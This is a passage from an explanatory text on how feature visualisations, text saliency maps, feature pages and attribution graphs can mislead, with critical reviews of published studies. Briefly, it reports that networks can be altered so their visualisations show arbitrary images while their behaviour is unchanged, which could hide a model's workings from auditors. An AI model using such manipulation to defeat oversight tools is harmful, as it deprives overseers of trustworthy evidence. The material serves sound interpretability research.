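A learned prior has a much stronger influence. The maker trains a second model on real images, for example a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. Activation maximisation then adjusts this list instead of the pixels, so it can only produce pictures that the generator can make. The results look the most like photographs, but they may contain things the neuron ignores. For instance, if a neuron responds to fur, a generator that has rarely produced fur without an animal may draw a whole dog.

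The way the software represents the image can affect the result. Olah and colleagues adjusted a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, rather than individual pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail did not dominate. They treated colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training photographs. This method can still produce any image in principle, but the pictures looked quite different and developed faster. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change merely speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks in the neuron's activation. Smooth shapes and natural colours are therefore weak evidence about the neuron itself.

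### Separating the network from the regulariser

A maker can change the regulariser and see what stays the same. Baust and colleagues used VGG-19 to make several images for the class "king crab", with 160 steps each. Blurring only the changes made at each step produced fine details but no coarse shapes. Blurring the image itself produced coarse shapes as well, and some images included people in the background holding the crab. Blurring can't add people to an image, so they probably came from the network, which had learned from photographs of people holding crabs.

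A developer who saw only the images with fine details would have missed this possible bias. A property that appears under several regularisers probably comes from the network, but one that appears under only one may too. The absence of something from a feature visualisation is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it.

The opposite test keeps the regulariser fixed and changes the network. Nielsen and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on a set of photographs with 20 classes. They left the photographs unchanged for one network, replaced the backgrounds with black for another and with random noise for a third, and used a mixture of unchanged and black-background photographs for the fourth. They then made feature visualisations for all four with the same penalty on large pixel values.

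The images from the network trained on unchanged photographs were mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant". The network trained on black backgrounds produced recognisable ears and eyes for "cat", and an orange pot with green leaves for "potted plant". The network trained on the mixed set produced parts of a table under the plant. The regulariser was the same, so these differences must come from the networks.

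However, the network with the least readable images was the most accurate on ordinary photographs. It classified 94.8% of the validation images correctly, compared with 83.6% for the network trained on black backgrounds. The readability of a network's images is therefore not a reliable guide to how much it has learned or how well it works. Nielsen and colleagues judged the quality of the images only by eye.

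Readers may also see only the networks that produce clear pictures. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found images from standard networks hard to make sense of. They show images from networks trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs in the main text and those from standard networks in an appendix. A reader who skips the appendix may get too favourable an impression of the method.

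A single image can also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. To show more of them, Olah and colleagues optimise a group of images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. One of their images seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The more varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. They then looked at photographs that strongly activated the neuron, which broadly confirmed the idea. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

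The best argument for feature visualisations is that they suggest hypotheses that real photographs can disprove. Images optimised to differ from one another need the same caution as single images, because optimising for difference can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

Other researchers also compare synthetic images with real ones, though usually less strictly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows feature visualisations for concepts found in a network, such as those the network uses for "golf ball", next to the pieces of photographs that most activate the same concepts. It concludes that the synthetic images reflect these concepts. *Probing the Probes* makes a similar comparison for six concepts, including "boat" and "horse", and finds exaggerated features related to each. But a horse is easier to see in an image if you already know the image is supposed to show one. Asking people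 who don't know the concept to match the synthetic images to the photographs would be a harder test.

### How well people predict activations

If a feature visualisation shows what a neuron responds to, it should help people predict which photographs will activate that neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, the network Olah and colleagues had used. Participants saw nine images with very high activations for one feature map and nine with very low ones, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet.

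Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 feature maps. They chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

Photographs again worked better in a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 feature maps. Experts did no better than people with no background in the subject. In the first experiment, it made little difference whether the researchers had picked a feature map at random or because it seemed easy to interpret, which partly answers the worry that publications show only the best examples.

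Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because participants had to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people usually want to know how a network treats real images. Still, we can't tell from the experiment whether synthetic images are better for predicting how a network responds to unusual inputs.

The feature visualisations also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the procedure at the activation level photographs reach, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. The recognisable shapes in a finished image therefore seem to develop only at activations far above those of real photographs.

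Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images have an advantage because they separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. In photographs, dogs' eyes usually come with dogs' faces, so it is hard to tell which matters to the neuron. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a plain square covered the area whose removal reduced the activation most. In the other, the square covered the area whose removal left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

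The researchers recruited 323 online workers and assigned 50 to each of five groups in the main experiment. One group saw no reference images, and the other four each saw one of the following: nine feature visualisations, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The table compares the main results of both studies. Its margins are two standard errors, and guessing would give 50%.

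| Task and reference images | Feature visualisations | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment: nine high and nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | Close to 50% |
| Second experiment: nine high and nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | Not tested |
| Second experiment: one high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered areas: nine high | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% | 60 ± 3% |

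In the task with covered areas, feature visualisations improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no images, and photographs helped just as much. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, was right 63% of the time without any knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only slightly higher than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

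These results count against the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better, at least for this method and network. The test was fairly coarse, though, because the squares were all the same size and too large to isolate something as small as an eye. People also did better when the two copies had very different activations.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a large experiment to test how well people could interpret the units of nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and the latest designs appeared to be even harder to interpret than older ones.

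Wong and colleagues found more encouraging results. They showed people visualisations of five features that a network used to recognise an unnamed class, together with the weight of each feature. Participants then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 36% of the time for an ordinary network, barely above the 33% expected by chance, and 63% of the time for a network whose final layer used only a few features per class. Feature visualisations may therefore be more useful when a decision depends on only a few features. Wong and colleagues did not test whether photographs would have worked as well.

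### How far the images can be trusted

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that feature visualisations can be completely unrelated to how a network normally behaves. They altered networks so that the visualisations showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before. In one case, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units in a layer had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

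Doing this requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone would try it. But because a company could in theory use it to hide something from a regulator, they advise against relying on feature visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained.

They also examined an unaltered Inception V1. If an image made for the class "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In each layer, they compared the activations from synthetic images with those from photographs of the same class, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

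Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, but their test supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. It covered images made for the final layer and showed that the network processes them differently from photographs to reach a high class score. Such images could still contain some of the features that matter in photographs. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance with feature visualisations of intermediate layers, so those images must have conveyed something about how the network responds to photographs.

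Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits on what anyone can infer from the images alone. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint between the two values for any other image, we will never be wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

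The two-pixel neuron shows why. Its activation, 3x₁ − 2x₂, is highest for the image (1, 0), at 3, and lowest for (0, 1), at −2. A different neuron, with activation 2 + x₁ − 4x₂, has the same maximum and minimum for the same two images, so perfect feature visualisations of the two neurons would be identical. But for an all-black image, the first neuron's activation is 0, closer to the minimum, and the second's is 2, closer to the maximum.

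The guarantee holds only under very strong assumptions, such as the activation being a straight-line function of a single input. However, the proof concerns the worst case, so feature visualisations may still be informative about the networks people actually train. The proof also doesn't cover the use of additional photographs, such as one of a black object, which would distinguish the two neurons in the example.

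The two sides give similar practical advice. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never give a complete understanding by itself, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Both recommend combining the images with real examples. It is less clear how much the synthetic images add to the photographs. In Zimmermann and colleagues' task with covered areas, a mixture of both was no better than photographs alone. But participants had to make predictions from a fixed set of images, and none of these experiments tested whether synthetic images help people form a hypothesis and then search for photographs that contradict it.

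### The settings a reader needs

Olah and colleagues give most of the settings for their images in a short note. They used 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and removed the padding. Readers need details like these, and a few others, to judge a feature visualisation.

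| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Network and training | The same regulariser can give noise for one network and a recognisable cat for another |
| Target, including its layer and whether it is a neuron, channel, class score or probability | A class probability can rise because evidence for other classes disappears |
| Starting image and random seed | Different starting points can lead to different peaks |
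| Number of steps, learning rate and optimiser | An image stopped early may show little that is recognisable |
| Representation of the image | It can affect smoothness and colour |
| Regularisers, their strengths and the order of any transformations | They can add smoothness or hide fine patterns |
| Training data of any learned prior | Objects in the picture may come from that data |
| Number of images made and how the maker selected them | One image may show only one of several things that activate the target |
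| Activation reached, compared with the highest activation from real photographs | The image may describe behaviour that no photograph produces |

Recent work often visualises targets that are harder to specify. *SALVE* visualises features that a sparse autoencoder has extracted from a network's activations. The autoencoder is a second model, trained to describe each set of activations with a small number of features, and training it differently could produce different features. *Probing the Probes* visualises a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and that direction depends on the method used to find it. In both cases, naming the network and the layer isn't enough to identify what the image shows.

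It also helps to print the feature visualisation next to photographs that activate the same target. Some of these photographs should activate it moderately, because the synthetic image shows only an extreme.

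## Displays made for language models

To show what a language model responds to, researchers colour the words of a sentence, collect the passages that most activate one part of the model, or draw the steps of a computation as a graph. The choices behind these displays are as hard to see as those behind a heatmap over a photograph.

A language model divides text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text. The target of an explanation is often one of these scores.

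### From word pieces to coloured words

Attribution methods score tokens, but a heatmap over a sentence usually colours whole words. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", each scoring 0.2, while "dull" is a single token scoring 0.5. If the software adds the token scores, "unwatchable" gets 0.6 and a deeper colour than "dull". If it averages them, "unwatchable" gets 0.2 and "dull" looks more important.

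Adding the token scores within each word suits scores that measure contributions, because it preserves the total, as it does with the colour channels of a pixel. In the example, the four token scores total 1.1. The two word scores also total 1.1 if the token scores are added, but only 0.7 if they are averaged. However, adding can cancel out scores with opposite signs. A word whose tokens score 0.6 and −0.5 gets 0.1 and looks almost irrelevant, although both tokens had a large effect.

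Gradient methods require a choice about how to combine scores. BERT, an older and widely studied language model, represents each token with 768 numbers, and a gradient method scores each number separately. The software has to combine these into one score per token. Models also split words into tokens differently, which can partly explain why two heatmaps of the same sentence differ.

### Attention weights as a source of colour

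Many heatmaps over text show attention weights instead of attribution scores. Most current language models are transformers, which use attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) assigns that token and the ones before it non-negative weights that add up to one. The weights are convenient to display because the model already computes them, but researchers disagree about whether they explain its output.

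The main objection is that a weight shows how much information the head copies from a token, not what that information does to the output. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, separate the two in a formula for a token's direct contribution, which amounts to:

contribution of a token = Σ over layers and heads (attention weight × effect of the copied information on the output score)

Suppose a single attention head gives "film" a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. If, before weighting, the information from "film" has an effect of 0.1 on the target, the score for "negative", and the information from "dull" has an effect of 2, their contributions are 0.08 and 0.4. A heatmap of the weights would highlight "film", although "dull" contributed five times as much.

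Gong and colleagues tested several methods on a model that describes photographs, so their results concern image regions rather than words. They removed the highest-scoring 30% of each image and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original description, on a scale where the full image gives 100 and a blank one gives 0. Removing the regions with the highest attention weights lowered this value only to 73.5, compared with 50.3 for their own method. Attention weights did better than Grad-CAM in this test, but they did worst of the seven methods in the reverse test, which adds the highest-scoring regions to a blank image.

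The formula leaves out indirect effects, in which information passes through other tokens or layers first. Gong and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, so they accept that their maps may not be the most faithful available. They then rewarded models during training for maps that fall inside boxes marking the relevant part of the image. After this training, a map that highlights the right object is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model was rewarded for producing such maps.

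### How people read coloured text

Readers may misread the colours even if the scores are right. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with words in different shades of red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers chose the colours at random, which let them separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of its other properties.

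Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ones. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important even though the colour marked it as important.

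The workers' rating of a word also depended on its rank in the sentence, so changing the colours of other words could change the rating. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, later found that the colouring of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. They question whether people should keep presenting these explanations word by word.

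Schuff and colleagues repeated the first study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then in English with real integrated gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. Long words often consist of several tokens. If a display adds the token scores together, these words tend to get deeper colours, and readers may also overrate them because of their length.

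Bar charts removed the effect of word length in the third study, because a bar can have the same width for every word and a long word no longer gets more colour. Correcting the shades with a statistical model of people's errors reduced a drift in the ratings as participants worked through the sentences.

### Pages of top examples

A feature page is meant to show what one part of a model responds to in general. The part may be a neuron or a feature that a sparse autoencoder extracted, as in *SALVE*. The page typically lists the passages that activate that part most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted. A person or another language model then looks for something the passages share and writes a label.

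A display of the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can only include sentences from the collection searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer using several collections. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these lists would probably give the neuron a confident but misleading label.

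Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

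Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be similar. A clear pattern among them may come from this arrangement rather than from anything particular to the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

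Showing only a feature's strongest activations also hides how it behaves the rest of the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, adds passages with activations at various levels down to zero. It takes its passages from web text, conversations and other public collections, and lists the output tokens that each feature most promotes or suppresses.

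These additions did not prevent errors. Ameisen and colleagues studied features for adding two-digit numbers, where they could check every possible problem. They had thought, based on ordinary passages, that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions often fit the same text, because such sums end in 5, but only the first fits 2 + 3. Most features can't be checked this way because they have no complete set of inputs to test.

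### Controls with random weights

Feature pages can be tested using randomised models, much as saliency maps can. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. If feature pages show what a model has learned, the features from the random copies should be much harder to interpret.

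They measured this with a common automated test. A language model reads the top passages for a feature and writes a description. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges which marks fit the description. For the larger models, features from trained and random versions got similar scores. The gap was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

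The scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. This helps explain why the random models scored so well. In a random model, the word "bank" can still enter with the same numbers every time, and the random layers preserve some of that regularity. The autoencoder can use it to produce a feature for "bank". The page would show ten passages with "bank" highlighted, and a model given the label "the word bank" would do well on the test. The label would be correct even though the feature showed nothing about what the model learned in training.

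Heap and colleagues did find that features from random models usually responded to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The results therefore give reason to doubt the score as evidence of learning, but not to doubt every feature found in a trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder's training. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let them move only slightly from their random starting point, and trained the rest. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts.

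Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on an artificial dataset built from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features were recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Autoencoders can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using features other than the ones that generated them.

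*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the fish because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper similarly analyses a BERT model with random weights and finds activations that correlate with whether a film review is positive.

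Correcting for the number of tests removes that result. An effect that clearly beats chance but is no larger than in a random network is harder to detect, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the model. With 20 randomised versions, a trained model that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Even a small difference can pass this test. If the trained model scores 0.90 and the best random one scores 0.88, the result passes, but most of the score has nothing to do with training.

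Random weights are one control among several. Reinitialising a single part of the model tests whether the result depends on that part, and shuffling the labels tests whether it depends on the concept. None of these controls solves what the paper describes as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework, so a feature page can still be a useful source of ideas without a statistical test.

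According to *Go Figure* (2025), the salmon study's only figure shows the results before the correction, and many readers have misunderstood the study's message even though the text repeats it throughout. *Go Figure* recommends printing the corrected results beside the uncorrected ones, and fading weak results instead of hiding them.

### Attribution graphs

A feature page describes a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to show how features combine to produce a particular token. In one example, a model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the output.

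The nodes of a graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs and error terms. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another:

edge = activation of the source × weight between source and target

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an edge of 0.6, and another with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.1 has an edge of −0.1. The target receives 0.5 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

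These features and weights belong to a substitute for the original model. Transformers alternate between attention layers and layers that process each token position separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the second type with a cross-layer transcoder, a model they had trained to reproduce the outputs of those layers with a small number of active features. For an 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. (They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

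To explain a single prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute model departs from the original. The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the models work in the same way. In the graph, each error term is a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

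### What pruning and grouping leave out

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the software removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edge weights or set negative ones to zero, then scale the weights of the inputs to each node so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, so a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

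The table shows how different pruning thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, which is another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors. This is different from completeness in integrated gradients.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
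| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236 and looks more like a finished explanation, but it accounts for much less of the computation. Readers can't tell this unless the score appears next to the graph.

Published diagrams are usually simpler still, because the researchers merge related features by hand into boxes called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts become one box, which makes sense because only the first letter matters. Other groups are looser, such as the "Michael Jordan" box in another graph, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also leave out parts they consider necessary but boring,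 and they did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a later attempt to automate the grouping by measuring how features respond to a set of related prompts. Its graphs for two questions about capital cities had an average completeness score of 0.83. Two examples are too few to show that the method works generally, but others can reproduce the grouping because the procedure is fixed.

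The method itself causes some omissions. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When a model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention weights to these graphs. The original graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the suppression of one of those features determined the answer.

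Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, they reversed the activation of the features for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, which has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. They also removed features and measured the effect on other features. Across many pairs, the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

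The tests are coarser than the graphs, however. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. The arrows in a diagram are therefore more reliable as a rough account of which groups matter than as a step-by-step record of the computation. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes an open-source program, circuit-tracer, that computes such graphs for models with suitable transcoders and lets users test them by changing a feature and seeing what happens to the output.

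## What a heatmap does and does not show

Readers of a paper or medical report usually have only the heatmap itself and can't test it by randomising the network's weights or planting a watermark. Their eyes go straight to the brightest part, but what a bright patch means depends on several facts outside the picture, so it is safer to find those first.

### An order for reading a heatmap

A careful reader leaves the hot region until last:

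1. Find the target and its value. Which class does the map explain, how high was its score or probability, and did the model choose it?
2. Find the scale. What score does the hottest colour stand for, and do the other maps in the set use the same scale?
3. Find the sign convention. Can a bright region count against the target? Does a blank region mean zero, or a negative score that the software removed?
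4. Find the baseline, if the method has one. With what image do the scores compare this one, or what filled the parts that the method covered?
5. Look at the hot region, and describe it in a sentence that includes the answers to the other questions.

The earlier photograph of a dog and a cat shows why the order matters. Its six attribution scores for "dog", from −0.8 for the cat to 2.0 for the dog's face, add up to 1.6. If they come from integrated gradients with a black baseline, and a black image gets a dog score of −0.5, the photograph's dog score is −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1. If its cat score is 3.0 and there are no other classes, the probability of "dog" is only 13%.

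A reader who follows the list will find that the dog's face raised the dog score by 2.0 compared with a black image, but that the network still classified the picture as "cat". A reader who starts with the hot patch will probably conclude, mistakenly, that the network classified it as a dog.

Each fact missing from the caption weakens that sentence. Without the baseline, the reader knows only that the face raised the score compared with some other image. If the caption also leaves out the sign convention, the reader can't tell whether the face raised or lowered the score.

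### Why the output has to come with the map

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a reader sees a map without the model's output. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. People can use these photographs to claim refunds, and a platform that rejects one may have to justify its decision on appeal, so the team asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence.

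An early version of the detector classified 96 of 100 photographs as real, although an AI tool had edited one region of each. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the model's outputs, still returned a valid map for all 100. Only the maps for the 4 photographs that the detector had identified as edited had a positive score anywhere.

RISE hides different parts of the photograph and averages the detector's outputs, which are positive for "AI-generated" and negative for "real". If the output stays negative whichever parts are hidden, every average is negative too, and the map contains no evidence of AI generation.

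Suppose a forgery detector scores three regions −5.0, −4.9 and −4.8. Min-max scaling turns these scores into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the third region appears bright and a reader might think it revealed a forgery. Printing the detector's verdict next to the map would prevent this mistake.

Another method, which combines attention weights with gradients, returned 100 blank maps for an unrelated reason. The network's software computed one set of attention weights to report and another to produce the output, so the method received no gradients from any of the 24 layers. Anyone who took a blank map to mean that nothing was suspicious would have been misled by a software fault.

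A map can also be empty when the detector correctly identifies a forgery. Kuturin and colleagues later tested a better detector on 200 edited photographs. It caught 75 of them, but only 5 of the RISE maps had any positive scores. At least 70 correct detections therefore came with a map with no positive evidence for them.

The detector also affected which methods seemed to work. Kuturin and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of each map and compared the drop in the detector's output with the drop for a random map. On edited photographs, no method did measurably better than the random map with the early detector, but 12 of 17 maps did with the later one. A method's good results on one model are therefore weak evidence about its maps for another, especially if the second model gives nearly the same output for every image.

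### Hot regions

A heatmap scores pixels, so a hot region on an object does not show that the model recognised the object, though people often read it that way. The pixels of a dog's head also contain fur, edges and colours. For example, a heatmap for the neuron that responded to both dogs' heads and a spoon could be hot over a dog's head without showing which of these properties mattered.

A hot region may also fall on the right object by chance. Kuturin and colleagues compared the heatmaps with a control, a blob at the centre of every photograph. The blob did not depend on the detector, but it matched the edited regions about as well as the best heatmap, scoring 0.462 against 0.466. A perfect match would score 1, and a random map scored 0.170. Many of the edits were near the centre, where the main object of a photograph often is.

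A simple edge detector did even better on another measure. The highest point of its map fell inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs, more often than for any method that produced usable maps for every photograph. Before treating a well-placed hot spot as evidence, readers should therefore check how often a map made without the model would have a hot spot in the same place.

A heatmap can highlight an unexpected region and still be informative. Occlusion maps were among the best at finding regions that changed the AI-image detector's output, but they scored only 0.256 for matching the edited regions. This low score is plausible because an editing tool can leave traces beyond the region it was asked to change.

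### Cold regions and the limits of guessing from scores

A cold region may still matter to the model's output if it resembles the baseline, if it counts against the target but the map doesn't show negative scores, or if it contains one of two features that are each enough to produce that output.

Even a score of exactly zero from integrated gradients or SHAP doesn't show that a pixel has no influence, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

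To see the problem, suppose a single pixel has brightness v = 0.6 and the baseline is black (v = 0). The table shows three possible models.

| Model's output | Output at the baseline (v = 0) | Output for the image (v = 0.6) | Attribution score | Output if the pixel brightens to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 plus the distance between v and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
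| 0.8 minus the distance between v and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

When a model has only one input pixel, completeness requires that pixel's score to equal the whole change in output from the baseline. That change is zero for all three models, so the pixel scores zero in each, even though brightening it does nothing in one model, raises the output in another and lowers it in the third. Linearity extends the example to images with many pixels, because adding separate functions of the other pixels does not affect this pixel's score.

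Now suppose a user sees only the score and has to say whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. Whatever rule the user follows, it must treat the two models that react to the pixel alike, since their scores are the same. If the rule answers "raise" with probability h, it is right about one model with probability h and about the other with probability 1 − h. These add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models always exists under their assumptions, and therefore:

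sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the chance that the user's rule gives a correct answer when the model behaves in one way, and specificity is the chance that it does when the model behaves in the other. Both are values for the model on which the rule does worst.

The theorem assumes that the pixel can take a continuous range of values and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range of changes that interests the user. A black baseline usually does, unless the pixel is itself nearly black. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and bend freely outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size can do this. The theorem doesn't apply to purely linear models, for which the common methods give the right answer.

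The theorem shows that a pixel's score cannot by itself tell us what would happen if the pixel changed a little. A score of zero can still be a correct measure of how much the pixel contributed compared with a black image. People do confuse the two. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial researchers who took SHAP scores close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, and the gradient does correctly give the effect of a small enough change.

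The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them made up of small images. They changed one pixel or table column at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but were also close to guessing on images.

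The theorem cannot explain why the gradient failed on images. A slight change to a single pixel barely affects the output of most networks, and viewers rarely draw conclusions from one pixel. The experiments are therefore a good reason not to trust the colour of individual pixels, but they are weaker evidence about whether a large hot patch matters.

To find out directly whether a pixel matters, one can change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes this takes:

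chance of finding an effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

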